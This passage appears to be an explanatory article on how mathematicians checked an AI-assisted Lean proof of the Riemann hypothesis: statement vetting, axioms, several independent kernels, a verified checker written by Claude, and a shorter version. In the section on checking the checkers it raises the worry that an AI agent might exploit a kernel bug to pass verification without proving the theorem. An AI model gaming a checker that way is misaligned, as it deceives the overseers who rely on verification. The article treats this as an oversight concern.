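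The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs written to deceive, and recommends the strictest checks for both. Xena set out four questions to ask about such code eight days before Alpöge's release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library, and human experts review what goes into it.

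| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which was already part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement, and not one that looks like it? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib |
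| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in a checker? | Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

The third question matters because a familiar term could be redefined anywhere in 17 million lines of code. If the code defined its own zeta function, a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" could be about something else. The separate file can't contain such a definition, since it imports nothing from Alpöge's code.

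Checkers also have to look at the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new axiom, even "the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the code will still compile. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the axioms behind the five theorems in the release. There are only three, all standard in Lean.

### The part that people had to read

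No program could answer the first question. In words, Mathlib's two-line Lean statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The release also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statement for all five theorems, or 24 with the list of axioms, and goes through them clause by clause.

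Without the condition that s isn't a negative even number, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is zero at −2, whose real part isn't ½. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. In Lean, however, every function has a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 at 1. The first formal version of the hypothesis didn't exclude 1, and two mathematicians noticed the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since it isn't 0, excluding 1 makes no difference.

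A mistake like that is fairly safe, because a false statement can't have a valid proof. Xena gives another example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. The whole numbers in that version include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement compiles but no proof of it would. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined the zeta function so that it had no zeros at all, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true and the proof would pass every other check.

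It helped that people had written the statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, because neither Alpöge nor Claude could then choose a convenient wording. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the zeta function and the hypothesis to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. But three of the statements about L-functions came with the release, so they needed fresh scrutiny. In two of them, changing a "less than" to "less than or equal to" would have made the statement false.

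Other theorems require people to read much more. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

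The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case for an overseer because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century and the library already contained the definitions. A bank's lending policy has neither advantage, so closing the specification gap would probably be a much larger share of the work.

### Checking the checkers

Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program that checks every step, accepts it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people had found very few serious bugs in the kernel over many years. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs, and several turned up within a short time. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

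One precaution is to use several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to prove that a checker works. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains what this leaves open. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it was checked by the official Lean kernel. The compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also have a bug. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method.

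Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche, a checker that accepted it. Con-leche's reliability rests on a proof about its code, so relying on it doesn't require trusting Claude. Two checkers that Claude didn't write, the official kernel and the independent nanoda, also accepted the Riemann proof.

The checks were quick for a proof of this size. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and checking it takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

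Checking a large proof can make a checker dependent on others. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, to look at it. His machine ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. An overseer who borrows the prover's computer has to trust it, which is one good reason for dozens of people to repeat the check independently.

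Interpreting the results also required knowing that a checker can fail to accept a proof without rejecting it. The versions of con-leche and its translation that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict on the Riemann proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

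### The 76,000-line version

On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the full set of checks on the compact edition the next day, and six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. The run took longer than con-leche's check of the original, at least partly because Lean's own kernels use only one thread.

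His computers didn't allow the sandbox, which isolates unknown code so that it can't interfere with the check. Andrew Sutherland's runs with the sandbox produced the same result.

The shorter version adds little certainty that the theorem is true, because software had already made that about as certain as it can. But it takes less work to recheck, and a person could feasibly read it. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading the compact edition would take 26 days and the readable one 104. Nobody would understand the proof at that speed, but a group of specialists could plausibly work through it.

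Even the claim that both versions prove the same theorems is not quite certain. The statements are worded identically, but the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and some of the lower-level definitions behind the wording differ. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that he hasn't formally checked that the definitions are equivalent. A difference that mattered would be surprising, since experts maintain both versions of Mathlib.

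### Certainty without understanding

A reader who trusts the checkers learns that the hypothesis is true, and can use it. Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, from 1976, is an example. With a bound that Eric Bach later worked out, the test declares a number n prime if it passes a fixed calculation for every base up to 2(ln n)². For a 600-digit number, that is about 3.8 million calculations. The proof that the test never makes a mistake assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Now anyone can rely on it without having read a line of Alpöge's proof. (Other methods could already settle whether a number is prime without the hypothesis, so the practical gain here is small.)

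The same reader doesn't learn why the hypothesis is true, or which ideas in the proof would work on other problems. Mathematicians usually want a proof to learn these things as much as to learn whether a result is true. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were. A result about fluids, with both a human-readable proof and a Lean version, came first, and the Riemann proof came last. The Lean and Mathlib communities had full confidence in the Riemann proof but left it to others to explain the ideas.

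Rubinstein has started on this with a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen claims in the language of classical number theory, none of which it fully proves. For now, a reader can see how the hypothesis follows from those claims but has to rely on Lean for the claims themselves. The guide is also ordinary prose, so it could contain mistakes that the Lean proof doesn't.

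Someone who only has to decide whether to accept the theorem doesn't need to understand its formal proof. Someone who wants to know how far to trust Claude's next argument, in a field without a proof checker, learns much less from it. The proof doesn't record how Claude found it, and people can't practice judging arguments on one that nobody can follow.

People can still check long arguments without Lean, but it is slow. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that set out to prove the same generalised hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of different AI models.
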